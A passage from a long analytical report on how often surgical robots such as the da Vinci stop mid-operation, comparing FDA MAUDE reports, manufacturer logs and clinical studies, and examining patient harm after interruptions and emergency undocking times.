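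This surge halved the share of reports that described system errors. *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2013) found 473 system errors among 4,798 reports up to the end of 2012, or 9.9%. With one more year of data, the count rose to 536, but the total number of reports more than doubled, so the share fell to 5.0%. The lower share does not necessarily mean that the robots became less likely to stop. The team also changed its categories between the two analyses. Its count of broken instruments and fallen pieces fell from 1,940 to 1,557, and adding reports under the same rules could not have lowered it.

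Later studies also found mostly instrument problems. *Malfunction Events in the US FDA MAUDE Database* (2022) compared gynaecology with other specialties using 679 reports from 2010 to 2020. Accessories made by Intuitive accounted for 73.3% of the events, the robot itself for 4.4% and the console for 1.5%. Surgeons converted in 4.4% of the events, and no report included a stated need to reschedule. Gynaecology and the other specialties did not differ significantly in how surgeons completed the operations.

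The absence of reports of rescheduling is surprising, because Alemzadeh and colleagues had found 270 cases by 2013. But the 679 reports were a small part of the database. Nik-Ahd, Souders and colleagues, in *Robotic Urologic Surgery*, analysed 19,783 reports for 2007 to 2017. A search that captures only a few percent of the reports can easily miss an uncommon outcome, so finding none is weak evidence that hospitals had stopped postponing operations.

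### The current figures

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, during which time surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. For every 100,000 operations there were 420.1 reports, including 55.2 reports of injuries, 3.1 of deaths, 21.8 of conversions (about one in 4,600 operations) and 2.1 of abandoned procedures (about one in 48,000).

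The totals in Alemzadeh and colleagues' earlier study work out at about 45 conversions and 15 rescheduled operations per 100,000. The reported rate of conversions has therefore roughly halved, and the rate of abandoned procedures has fallen to about a seventh. Better robots and more experienced teams may well explain some of this, but the studies also count differently. The earlier study includes operations that teams postponed before starting, which the newer one may not. It also divides by US operations only, whereas the newer study's 15.9 million looks like a worldwide total. If hospitals abroad report less to the FDA, including their operations would lower the rate without any improvement in safety.

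Other kinds of data give higher figures for machine failures. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) reports about 70 abandoned and 50 converted operations per 100,000, based on manufacturer logs from the X and Xi. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled clinical studies and found about 90 conversions per 100,000 because of malfunctions.

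### Why the single-port robot has much higher rates

The da Vinci SP passes its camera and instruments through a single port, whereas the X and Xi use several. Hsieh and Huang found much higher reported rates for the SP, and all the differences were statistically significant. The table shows their ratios alongside those Alemzadeh and colleagues found between specialties, which give a rough idea of how much the type of surgery can matter.

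| Reported outcome | SP compared with X and Xi | Cardiothoracic and head and neck surgery compared with other specialties, 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 29.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Abandoned or rescheduled | 16.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Conversion | 9.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Death | 6.2 times | 9.2 times |

Surgeons use the SP for a different mix of operations. A copy of an FDA clearance summary published by Innolitics lists urological, colorectal and chest operations suited to a single port, and certain throat operations through the mouth. *The da Vinci Single-Port Robotic Platform in General Surgery* reviews its use in general surgery. If surgeons used the SP only for the riskier specialties and the X and Xi only for the others, and the old ratios between specialties still held, the SP would have about nine times as many reported deaths. That is more than enough to explain the difference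 in deaths, but the SP would have only 1.3 times as many injuries and about three times as many conversions. Differences between specialties therefore can't explain most of the gap, although differences in the patients chosen within each specialty could add to it.

The rates depend on an estimate of how many SP operations took place. If the true number were twice the estimate, all four ratios would halve. An underestimate could make the SP look worse than it is, but it would change every ratio by the same factor, so it cannot explain why the ratio for injuries is five times the ratio for deaths.

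Sakaguchi, Nakauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic single-port versus multi-port distal gastrectomy for gastric cancer*, describe single-port surgery as technically demanding. Instruments that enter side by side have less room, and surgeons have had less practice with the single-port robot. Both could lead to more injuries and conversions. However, Yankovsky and Kreaden, in *A systematic literature review and meta analysis of clinical outcomes*, pooled studies of cancer surgery and found similar rates of conversion, complications and death with single-port and multi-port robots. Both work for Intuitive, which has an interest in the result.

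Clinical studies of this kind are also poorly suited to detecting rare failures. If the X and Xi have a reported conversion rate close to the overall 21.8 per 100,000, the SP's rate would be about 0.2%. That would mean about three conversions among the 1,512 single-port gallbladder removals in the clearance summary, too few to distinguish from conversions for ordinary surgical reasons. The pooled results make a large difference in overall outcomes unlikely, but they can't rule out a difference in how often the machine fails.

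Events involving the SP may be more likely to reach the FDA. The order of the ratios fits this explanation. A death is hard to overlook with any model, so more thorough reporting would raise the death ratio least. Whether a complication counts as a reportable injury is more a matter of judgement, and injuries have the highest ratio. Some additional reports could come from medical journals. Alemzadeh and colleagues noted that 40 of their reports came from articles or legal disputes that had reached the manufacturer. Surgeons publish a lot about new robots, and if Intuitive files a report for each complication it reads about, a model with few operations could quickly reach a high rate. Hsieh and Huang's figures do not show whether this happened.

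The SP's design might explain why abandoned procedures are 16 times as common, which more thorough reporting would not necessarily do. The SP has a single arm that holds everything, so the team cannot disable a failed arm and continue with the others, as it sometimes can on an X or Xi. If the robot becomes unusable, the surgeon will usually have to make more cuts to switch to manual keyhole surgery, because one small cut is a poor starting point. Specific defects may also have contributed. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Single Port System* (2024) records a recall that began in March 2024, in the middle of the FDA's three classes of seriousness. One recall is not much evidence, since the other da Vinci models have had several.

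Differences in reporting and surgical difficulty together seem the most likely explanation for the injuries, and the type of surgery for the deaths. The conversions and abandoned procedures are harder to explain unless the machine contributed. Andonian and colleagues had already cautioned that MAUDE is not intended for comparing event rates between devices, and Hsieh and Huang call for registries to check the differences they found. A registry of every SP and Xi operation, including the uneventful ones, would provide a reliable count for calculating event rates. If the ratios between the two systems' rates then fell close to one for similar operations, reporting would have been the main cause of the differences.

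## How far do the reports understate how often robots stop?

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, so whether a machine stop reaches MAUDE depends mainly on the manufacturer. Manufacturers file more than 95% of MAUDE reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives manufacturers 30 days after they become aware of a reportable event, or five working days if the event calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health.

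Suppose the robot stops during the gallbladder operation while nothing is bleeding. A nurse presses Recover, and the surgeon finishes as planned. If Intuitive learns of the stop from a complaint or from the robot's data, it must still judge whether a repeat would be likely to do serious harm. One reviewer could reasonably say no because the interlock worked and the patient was unharmed, while another could say yes because the next patient might be bleeding. If a company changes its view, its reporting rate will change even though its robots stop as often as before.

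A stop that appears only in the robot's logs is not exempt from reporting. FDA's *Attachment C*, a guide to inspecting manufacturers, states that information about an event can come from any source and that firms must provide the information they already have. But the stop must still meet the same test of likely harm as any other event.

### What distorts the trends

Late reports can put events in the wrong year. A study in the BMJ, summarised by MedTech Dive, examined about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Late filing was more common for high-risk devices (22.4% of reports with valid dates) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection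 of patient safety concerns*.

When one company reviews its old records and reports what it finds, the result can look like a sudden wave of failures on a chart of reports by filing date. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) quotes Becton Dickinson, one of the manufacturers with many late reports, as explaining that it had gone back through 2 million service records. Sorting events by the date they happened corrects this, as it did for the 2013 surge in robot reports, but only when the reports give valid dates.

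Duplicate reports inflate the totals. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that each source gets its own record, so if a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report one event, MAUDE holds four records of it. More sources probably report a death than a stop that staff cleared in a minute, so duplicates are likely to exaggerate the share of severe events.

Lawsuits have a similar effect. MAUDE has a code for reports from attorneys, and a claim may reach the manufacturer years after the operation. People sue because they believe the robot injured them, so litigation adds reports of injuries to the database but hardly any of harmless stops. A rise in the proportion of injuries could simply mean that more patients have sued.

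The malfunction count also depends on how manufacturers label their reports. If a manufacturer started filing system errors as malfunctions instead of "Other", the count would jump without any change in the robots.

Some events never get a report of their own. Until 2019 the FDA let certain manufacturers send summaries that it kept out of MAUDE. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* counted more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions reported this way in 2017. A newer programme lets eligible manufacturers file quarterly summaries of malfunctions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study from November 2026 that found the FDA had also continued summary reporting through undisclosed exemptions. Of the summary reports, 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures cover all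 medical devices, so they don't show how many of the events were robot stops.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA plans to replace MAUDE with its Adverse Event Monitoring System. In its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects users to be able to search device events back to 1986, compared with about ten years in MAUDE. This should make long-term trends easier to study.

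The change affects how the FDA processes and publishes reports. The FDA announced no new duty to report, so hospitals still don't have to report a stop that harms nobody. The FDA also warns that the new system contains duplicate and unverified reports, and that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs.

### Comparing MAUDE with the robots' logs

Logs avoid some of these problems because the robot records its own faults, whether or not anyone files a report. The log figures quoted earlier come from a talk by Marco Paciotti of Humanitas University in Milan, which Pham (2025) summarised for UroToday in *AUA 2025*. Paciotti used Intuitive's database to study all 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. In 2.45% of them, or about 45,000, the robot generated at least one troubleshooting message. Teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations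 and converted 0.05%.

A message may be only a warning rather than a machine stop, so 2.45% is not the rate at which robots stopped. But the figures suggest that most of these problems were manageable. Even if every abandoned or converted operation had followed a message, the team would still have used the robot to finish about 95% of the operations with messages.

The logs contain 70 abandoned procedures and 50 conversions per 100,000 operations, compared with 2.1 and 21.8 in Hsieh and Huang's MAUDE study. At face value, MAUDE includes about 3% of the abandoned procedures and 44% of the conversions. However, the two sources differ in several ways that could affect these percentages.

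The logs cover 2022, while the MAUDE study runs from 2015 to mid-2025. This difference in years can't explain the gap in abandoned procedures. The MAUDE rate of 2.1 per 100,000 over 15.9 million operations comes to about 330 abandoned procedures in ten and a half years, while the logs contain nearly 1,300 in 2022 alone. The gap in conversions is much smaller, and an unusual year could account for a good part of it.

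The logs leave out the single-port SP model, which has higher reported rates than the X and Xi. Removing the SP from the MAUDE figures would lower them and slightly widen both gaps.

**Stops before incision.** Pham does not define an abandoned procedure, so the logs may include operations that teams postponed after a failed start-up test. If the MAUDE figure excludes these, the comparison is unfair. If two-thirds of the logged cases were postponed before the anaesthetic, as in the hospital series mentioned earlier, about 23 per 100,000 would remain, which is 11 times the MAUDE figure. Postponements would have to make up 97% of the logged cases to account for the whole difference.

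The older MAUDE study, by Alemzadeh and colleagues, provides another check because its rate of about 15 per 100,000 includes postponed operations. The logged rate is four to five times as high. The older study's 45 conversions per 100,000 are close to the 50 in the logs. But this comparison sets robots from before 2014 against newer ones. If the older robots failed more often, as seems likely, the true gaps were larger.

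Some of the logged cases may have been stopped for reasons unrelated to the robot. For example, a surgeon might abandon an operation on finding that a cancer has spread, and such a case would not belong in MAUDE. For conversions, the MAUDE count probably covers more reasons than the logged rate does. It can include conversions for bleeding or difficult anatomy, whereas the logged rate of 0.05% is so low that it must exclude most of them. Counting only conversions caused by the machine would lower the MAUDE figure and widen the gap.

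MAUDE very probably understates abandoned procedures several times over, though the figure of 33 is too precise to rely on. It may also understate conversions by a factor of about two, but the evidence for that is weaker. The reporting rules would produce this pattern, because a conversion may leave the patient with a larger wound, which makes a report more likely, while a postponed operation often leaves no injury to report.

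The logs belong to Intuitive, which sells the robots and decides what counts as a message. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis without its cooperation. It is also unclear how the database identifies a conversion. A robot can record that staff removed its instruments, but it can't directly detect that the surgeon then opened the abdomen, so someone may have had to enter that information. If this step was often missed, the logs undercount conversions too. The figures could also be too low if the company's interests influenced them, since it benefits from lower numbers. Either error would mean that MAUDE misses even more than the comparison suggests.

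### What clinical studies add

The pooled analysis by Paciotti and colleagues, which found the 0.09% conversion rate mentioned earlier, covered 25 studies and 3,308,134 operations. It found malfunctions in 1.0% of operations and injuries caused by a malfunction in 0.01%.

Twenty-five studies totaling 3.3 million operations would average 132,000 each, far more than one hospital could supply. One or a few very large datasets must therefore account for most of the operations, but the margins of error suggest that they don't determine the result. If the researchers had added all the operations together, the margin around 1.0% would be about 0.01 percentage points either way. The published range, from 0.9% to 1.2%, is more than ten times as wide. This suggests a method that allows for real differences between studies, and such methods give a huge study only a little more weight than a moderate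 one. The large total therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

The pooled rates are still much lower than those in earlier reports from individual hospitals. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated that those earlier reports averaged 3% for malfunctions and 0.9% for conversions caused by malfunctions. The table compares the sources.

| Source | Malfunctions or alerts per 100,000 operations | Conversions per 100,000 | Abandoned or postponed per 100,000 |
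|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, 2015 to mid-2025 (Hsieh and Huang) | 420 reports of any kind | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| MAUDE, 2000 to 2013 (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 607 reports of any kind | 45 | 15 |
| Manufacturer's logs, 2022 | 2,450 operations with a message | 50 | 70 |
| Pooled studies | 1,000 | 90 | Not given |
| Earlier series from individual hospitals | 3,000 | 900 | Not given |

The hospital series probably overstate today's rates. Many describe older robots and inexperienced teams, and surgeons who have had trouble with a machine may be more likely to write about it. Staff who record every fault as it happens also catch small problems that nobody would report to the FDA. The true rate of conversions caused by the da Vinci is more likely to be near the 50 to 90 per 100,000 found in the logs and pooled studies than near either extreme.

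### Newer robots

Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius are newer rivals to the da Vinci. The FDA authorised the Versius in 2024 and cleared the Hugo in December 2025, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals outside the US. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* (Thayalan, Toubasey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies that compared one or both with the da Vinci in urology.

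In an Italian series of prostate removals, Piazza and colleagues reported malfunctions in about 15 of 106 operations with the Hugo (14%) and one of 203 with the da Vinci (0.5%). The difference is too large to be chance, but the ratio of 28 is unreliable because a second da Vinci malfunction would have halved it. The series ran from December 2023 to September 2024, and the Hugo's software was updated in March 2024, so the overall 14% doesn't show whether the update helped.

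Another Italian trial recorded 20 malfunctions in 50 operations with the Hugo, 38 in 50 with the Versius and 4 in 50 with the da Vinci. Some took up to 16 minutes to deal with. The da Vinci's rate in this trial was about 16 times its rate in the Piazza series, which suggests that the two teams counted very different things as malfunctions. Comparing robots within a study is therefore much safer than comparing them between studies, but it still has limits, because none of the trials assigned patients to robots at random and the teams usually had more experience with the da Vinci.

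Early problems can also dominate a small series. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 17 errors in 132 operations, 12 yellow and 5 red. Eight came in the first nine operations, just before a major software change, and the other nine came in the remaining 123. The software may have improved, but the staff were also learning to set up the robot. Only one operation needed a restart of the whole system, and that operation lasted 374 minutes.

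Some faults would not appear in a count of conversions or abandoned procedures. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* describes a series of bowel operations in which the Hugo twice failed to detect one of its arms when staff switched it on. A restart fixed the problem once. The other time, the surgeon operated with three arms, and an engineer repaired the fourth within 48 hours.

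*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024), a study of Asensus Surgical's Senhance robot, is unusually useful because it counts a malfunction only when the robot stopped the surgery. Problems that merely got in the way, such as colliding arms, are in a separate category. The results table lists malfunctions in 10 of 295 operations (3.4%), while the abstract gives 12 (4.1%). The abstract probably counts faults rather than operations, since the table shows that two operations had both a console fault and a camera or monitor fault, making 12 faults in 10 operations.

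With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Surgeons converted three of the 295 operations because of difficult anatomy or a complication, and none because the robot had stopped. A count of conversions caused by malfunctions would therefore miss all ten stops.

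## What happens to patients when a robot stops partway?

A patient who comes out of an interrupted robotic operation with an injury may have got it in any of four ways:

- *The original fault* moves an arm wrongly, or burns tissue, before anything halts it.
- *The stop itself* leaves an instrument clamped on tissue, or takes away the picture or tool that the surgeon needs.
- *The delay* lets bleeding and anaesthesia continue while staff troubleshoot.
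- *The replacement operation* may need a larger wound, more time or a different operating room.

An interlock can reduce only the harm from the original fault. We can't judge whether a stop was worthwhile without knowing which of the four causes of harm hurt the patient, and reports to the FDA often leave that out.

### What each kind of harm looks like

Alemzadeh and colleagues list heart and chest operations in which the fault itself injured the patient. In a 2010 report, a pair of forceps seemed stuck during a bypass, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In a 2012 report, an arm jumped and its forceps tore the patient's mammary artery, which runs inside the chest wall. The surgeon converted to open surgery because of the injury, so this patient would appear in any count of conversions even though the conversion did not cause the harm. An interlock that caught the jump sooner would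 have helped.

The danger of the stop itself is easiest to see in near misses. The *Citizen Petition* about the da Vinci 5 quotes a 2025 report from an operation to remove lymph nodes around large, pulsating vessels in the chest. The robot played a spoken warning that it was about to shut down. The screens then went black, and the arms froze in place and could not be removed. The surgeon finished the operation after the robot restarted, but until then nobody could have used it to control a bleeding vessel.

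In another report, the robot shut down while the surgeon was using electric current, and the instrument kept delivering it for two or three seconds after the surgeon's foot left the pedal. A second account of the same event suggests the current continued until the first restart. The patient was unharmed. Restarting can also create a hazard. In two of the petition's reports, the camera picture came back upside down, which could lead a surgeon to steer an instrument the wrong way.

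Delays vary widely. In the hospital series that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, a console failure delayed one operation by 15 minutes, and a series of gynaecological cancer operations included a 25-minute delay. The petition estimates that a da Vinci 5 takes 2 to 30 minutes to restart after a power failure, but acknowledges that data are limited. The effects may also outlast the delay. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites research that links interruptions, including system reboots, to surgical errors in bowel and gynaecological operations.

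Intuitive's *Safety Information* warns that switching to another method after a malfunction could mean a longer anaesthetic and more complications. In one of the petition's reports, a da Vinci 5 shut down and staff moved the patient to another operating room to try a second da Vinci. That attempt also failed, and the patient went to a different hospital for the replacement operation.

The petition quotes 15 reports, mostly of shutdowns and power failures. In five of them the team carried on with the same robot, in three it switched to another system, and in four it finished without a robot. One patient was transferred, and two excerpts do not give the outcome. None describes an injury, although the petitioners chose the reports to show how dangerous the problem is. This suggests that teams can usually recover from an interruption, but 15 selected reports are not a sound basis for estimating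 how often they fail.

### A chain of events: report 2240665

MAUDE report 2240665 shows how these harms can combine. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, an electronic component failed during a heart or chest operation and the robot went into a non-recoverable fault. The team had inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures for such faults. The surgeon chose to continue, working the camera by hand, rather than convert. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide pressure that kept the working space open, and an injury followed.

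Drugwatch's *da Vinci Robotic Surgery Complications*, a page on a website that refers patients to lawyers, describes a 2008 bypass that may be the same case, but the page gives no report number. In that account, the robot showed error 23, staff restarted it, and the error came back. The surgeon disabled the camera arm and moved the camera by hand for five or six hours. When the gas pressure fell, the heart twice pushed against the camera, which cut the right ventricle. The surgeon opened the chest to stitch the cut, and the operation lasted 14 hours.

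No interlock could have prevented the component failure, which was a matter for design and maintenance. The interlock probably worked correctly when it stopped the robot. If the code was 23, the robot had detected an unreliable data link, and arms that receive corrupted or late commands can move wrongly.

The best chance to change the outcome came during the hours of work with a hand-held camera. An interlock could have stopped the remaining arms from running while the camera arm was disabled, which would have pushed the surgeon to convert to open surgery much earlier. The patient would still have had an open operation, but probably a shorter one and without a cut to the heart. However, the same rule would block a surgeon who needed only two more minutes to close a vessel. Better training, or an agreed limit on how long to persist, might have worked as well without that drawback.

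Stopping the robot once the gas pressure fell would have achieved little, because a person was holding the camera and the heart was moving towards it. A pressure alarm might have given that person time to pull the camera back, and a backup gas supply might have kept the heart away from it.

The interlock's stop created the situation, and the surgeon's decision to continue made it far more dangerous, so attributing the injury to either one alone would be misleading. In a table of MAUDE data, though, the case would appear as one system error with one injury.

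### When nobody can tell whether the stop helped

Other reports contain too little detail for this kind of reconstruction. The petition cites one from December 2024 as evidence of a 25-to-30-minute delay and a switch to keyhole surgery. It cites the same report and a second one as evidence of a gallbladder injury. The petition does not establish whether an instrument damaged the gallbladder before the power failed, as the robot stopped, or while the surgeon was finishing by hand. The injury would be classified differently in each case.

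Reports of deaths give even less detail. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 reports of deaths up to 2012 and found that 27 gave no cause. At least 64 of the patients died after the operation, often from infection or bleeding, so the effect of any interruption during surgery would be hard to trace.

We therefore cannot tell whether the faults or the stops caused the injuries and the death that followed system errors in their larger study. The reports also don't show how many patients the stops saved. **The evidence in MAUDE therefore cannot establish whether stopping has hurt more patients than it has protected.** The robot's own records could settle some cases. A stop probably prevented harm if the records show an arm departing from the surgeon's commands just before the brakes came on, but it may have been a false stop if the arm was following commands accurately.

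### Fifteen problems in 544 chest operations

Hospital series have the advantage of including patients who came to no harm. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* (Ogihara, Omata and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 544 consecutive operations for tumours of the lung and the middle of the chest at a Tokyo hospital between 2012 and 2022. Robot problems occurred in 15 of them, all on the da Vinci Xi.

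In two operations, the robot stopped suddenly. In one, the assistant at the table was using an electric scalpel when the robot detected an abnormal current and halted at once. Ogihara and colleagues do not report whether the current was dangerous, so this may have been a false stop. In the other, the power cable had come unplugged. In two more operations, the instruments moved unevenly soon after the surgeon started at the console, and nobody found out why. Restarting the robot solved all four problems, and the surgeons resumed robotic work.

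The other 11 problems involved instruments. Six were broken or deformed instruments or cords, which staff replaced. The remaining five involved staplers, some of which stopped automatically. Three were being used on an airway and two on the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs. In one of the artery cases, the blade jammed on loose staples partway through the cut, and the assistant finished with a hand-held stapler. There was no bleeding in either artery case.

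No patient in the 15 cases needed an emergency conversion or had a complication during surgery, and none died within 90 days. Five had complications afterwards, including a stroke and a partly collapsed lung. The paper does not link these complications to the robot problems or give the complication rate for the other 529 patients, so the five cases may just reflect the risks of chest surgery.

These are reassuring results from an operation in which bleeding can be very dangerous. They show that a team can recover from a stop beside major vessels, but 15 cases are too few to estimate reliably how often teams fail to. Even if 18% of such problems led to an emergency conversion, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none among 15. For the four system problems alone, the same would be true even if the rate were 53%.

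### Are patients worse off after a conversion?

Much larger studies compare patients whose surgeons converted to open surgery with patients whose surgeons did not. *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion* covers about 26,500 people who had minimally invasive surgery to remove part of the colon for cancer. Of the patients whose operations were converted, 2.8% died within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The median hospital stay was five days for converted patients and four for the others.

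Most surgeons convert for reasons that are dangerous in themselves, so we can't conclude that a robot stop doubles the risk of death. *The breaking point in robotic pancreaticoduodenectomy*, a study of a major pancreas operation, reports bleeding that required a transfusion in 5 of 16 converted operations (31.3%) and 2 of 114 others (1.8%). Conversion may have added to the blood loss, but heavy bleeding is also an obvious reason to convert. This is an example of confounding, in which the patient's condition affects both the decision to convert and the outcome.

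Surgeons convert robotic operations for varied reasons. *How Does a Robotic Lung Resection Programme Evolve?* describes 46 conversions from the Versius robot. The most common reasons were slow progress or a wish to make the operation easier (14) and difficult anatomy (10). Eight followed unspecified technical difficulties and six followed bleeding or injury to a vessel. The only patient who died within 30 days had a converted operation, but also had a small chest, in which the instruments collided, and an unusual vein that surgeons had to rejoin. In *Multicenter study comparing outcomes of robotic versus video-assisted thoracoscopic resection*, bleeding or the need to control a vessel was the main reason for converting robotic lung operations.

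Robot faults cause only a small minority of conversions. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) puts the overall conversion rate in robotic surgery at about 1%. If machine faults cause 50 to 90 conversions per 100,000 operations, as the logs and pooled studies suggest, they account for roughly one conversion in 11 to 20. Average outcomes across all conversions are therefore a poor guide to outcomes after a machine fault.

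*What Is the Current Role and What Are the Prospects*, a review of robotic liver surgery, separates planned conversions, which surgeons make as a precaution, from emergency ones, which they make after something has gone wrong. It cites a European study that associated emergency conversions with five times the rates of complications and death within 90 days. A robot fault could lead to either kind, depending on whether the patient is bleeding when the robot stops.

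Few studies separate emergency conversions to open surgery from other conversions. *Did conversion to thoracotomy during thoracoscopic lobectomy increase post‐operative complications* reviews 13 studies of keyhole lung surgery, only four of which did so. Seven of the 13 found more complications after conversion, and six found no significant difference. Four compared converted patients with patients who had open surgery from the start and found similar results in both groups. This suggests that patients whose robot fails may do about as well as if the surgeon had planned an open operation, though they would still lose the benefits of keyhole surgery.

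Some evidence also suggests that conversion makes no difference to survival, but it is imprecise. *Effect of unplanned conversion to open surgery on resection margins and complications* combined 33 studies of keyhole pancreas surgery and found no effect on deaths within 30 days, whatever the reason for converting. Only four studies, with 551 patients, allowed a direct comparison, and the margin of error ran from 4 percentage points fewer deaths to 7 points more. Because the overall death rate was only 1.2%, that range easily includes a doubling of the risk.

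The few directly observed conversions caused by a machine fault had mild consequences. In *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi*, surgeons switched two stomach cancer operations to keyhole surgery because of machine trouble, and the patients lost 30 and 85 mL of blood. A third patient, whose surgeon converted to open surgery after an injury to the portal vein, lost 2,540 mL. None of the three had complications afterwards. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* reports two conversions to keyhole surgery after console malfunctions and attributes none of its four complications during surgery to the robot.

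Patients can be worse off even without a large wound. *Do robot-related complications influence 1 year reoperations and other clinical outcomes* looked at 320 spinal fusions in which a robot helped place screws. Abandoning the robot or exchanging a screw was associated with more transfusions and more than one extra day in hospital. But surgeons abandoned the robot because it could not reach the anatomy or match its map to the patient, so difficult spines may explain part of this.

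Machine faults could give researchers a better test of how conversion affects patients than other conversions do, because a position sensor's failure doesn't depend on whether the patient has scar tissue. Patients whose robots failed should resemble others having the same operation, except that their operations may have been longer, giving the robot more time to fail. A fair comparison would have to include everyone whose robot stopped, not just those whose surgeons converted, because surgeons may be quicker to convert when the patient is doing badly.

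Such a study looks feasible. According to the petition, surgeons performed about 2.68 million da Vinci operations in 2024, which would mean some 1,300 to 2,400 conversions for machine faults in a year. About 700 conversions would usually be enough to detect a rise in the death rate from 1.4% to 2.8%, although studying operations with lower death rates would require more.

### How quickly can a team reach the patient?

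*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent timed drills, from a hospital in Dresden. Six experienced teams went through three rounds of a simulated cardiac arrest with a mannequin attached to a da Vinci Xi or a Hugo. Undocking took an average of 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 seconds with the Hugo. The same staff had taken 4.0 and 5.6 minutes in routine operations.

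The time from the start of the emergency to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third, which was unannounced and took place months later. The teams improved mainly by beginning to undock sooner and moving more promptly to chest compressions. The undocking itself did not get faster. Even the slowest attempt, at 106 seconds, met the recommendation to start compressions within two minutes.

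Practice helped in other drills too. In one study that Hübler and colleagues cite, undocking time fell from 86 to 25 seconds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the time to convert fell by 55% over 20 simulated emergency conversions during prostate removal. Slower conversions had more errors, most often steps done in the wrong order. However, confidence is a poor guide to skill. At a community hospital that Büdeyri and colleagues describe, staff undocked faster after training but did not report feeling more confident.

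A cardiac arrest drill leaves out many of the dangers of a robot stopping during surgery. The Dresden mannequin had no bleeding vessel, and nobody had to free instrument jaws clamped on tissue. After undocking the robot, a surgeon treating a bleed still has to open the patient and find the vessel. Ryan and colleagues, who are planning a trial of emergency undocking, assume that teams will take an average of three minutes to reach the patient after declaring an emergency.

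An adult has about five litres of blood, and rapidly losing more than a third of it is life-threatening. The table shows how much a patient would lose at three illustrative rates of bleeding.

| Rate of bleeding | During a 41-second undocking | In three minutes | During a 25-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mL a minute | 7 mL | 30 mL | 250 mL |
| 100 mL a minute | 70 mL | 300 mL | 2,500 mL |
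| 500 mL a minute | 340 mL | 1,500 mL | More than the body holds |

With slow bleeding, there is time to try a restart. If the patient is losing 100 mL a minute, a practised team could undock safely, but a long attempt to fix the robot could be fatal. At 500 mL a minute, even three minutes is close to the limit, so someone has to press on the vessel before the robot is removed. Deciding promptly to stop troubleshooting may therefore matter more than undocking a few seconds faster.

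Ryan and colleagues asked 52 robotic surgery experts from ten countries to agree on what teams should do. All 40 who voted on the point agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way, either with a hand-held instrument or through an open wound. A stopped robot can sometimes still control bleeding, as long as its jaws keep their grip. Only 28 of the experts worked in units with a formal protocol for emergency undocking. The agreement is based on the experts' judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves outcomes.

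One interlock can delay the rescue. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, staff cannot drive the cart away while any arm is still attached to one of the tubes in the patient. This prevents the cart from dragging a tube through the abdominal wall. But the cart may also stay locked when a hurried team has pulled the tube out of the patient and left it attached to the arm. Staff then have to realise that a harmless tube is holding the cart in place, and detach it, before they can clear the space around the patient. If the power has also failed, they need to know how to use the cart's manual drive lever.

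## What is the record of machines that cut or treat automatically?

Bone-milling robots, eye lasers and radiotherapy machines automatically carry out a plan that a doctor has approved. They are closer to highly autonomous systems than the da Vinci is, because the person in charge is not making the movements when the machine stops, and the machine has a stored plan it could resume.

These machines also need an interlock that detects when the patient has moved, which a teleoperated robot can do without. If the gallbladder shifts, a surgeon at a console sees it and moves the instruments to match, but a machine that follows stored coordinates would keep cutting where the tissue used to be. Many of its stops are therefore caused by patient movement rather than a broken part.

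### How ROBODOC halts and starts again

The bone-milling robot TSolution One was originally called ROBODOC. Surgeons first used it in 1992, and its maker renamed it in 2014 (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017, *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*). The surgeon uses a CT scan to choose the implant and its position. In the operating room, staff fix the bone to the robot and register the bone, which means locating it in the robot's coordinates. The surgeon holds an override button during the milling.

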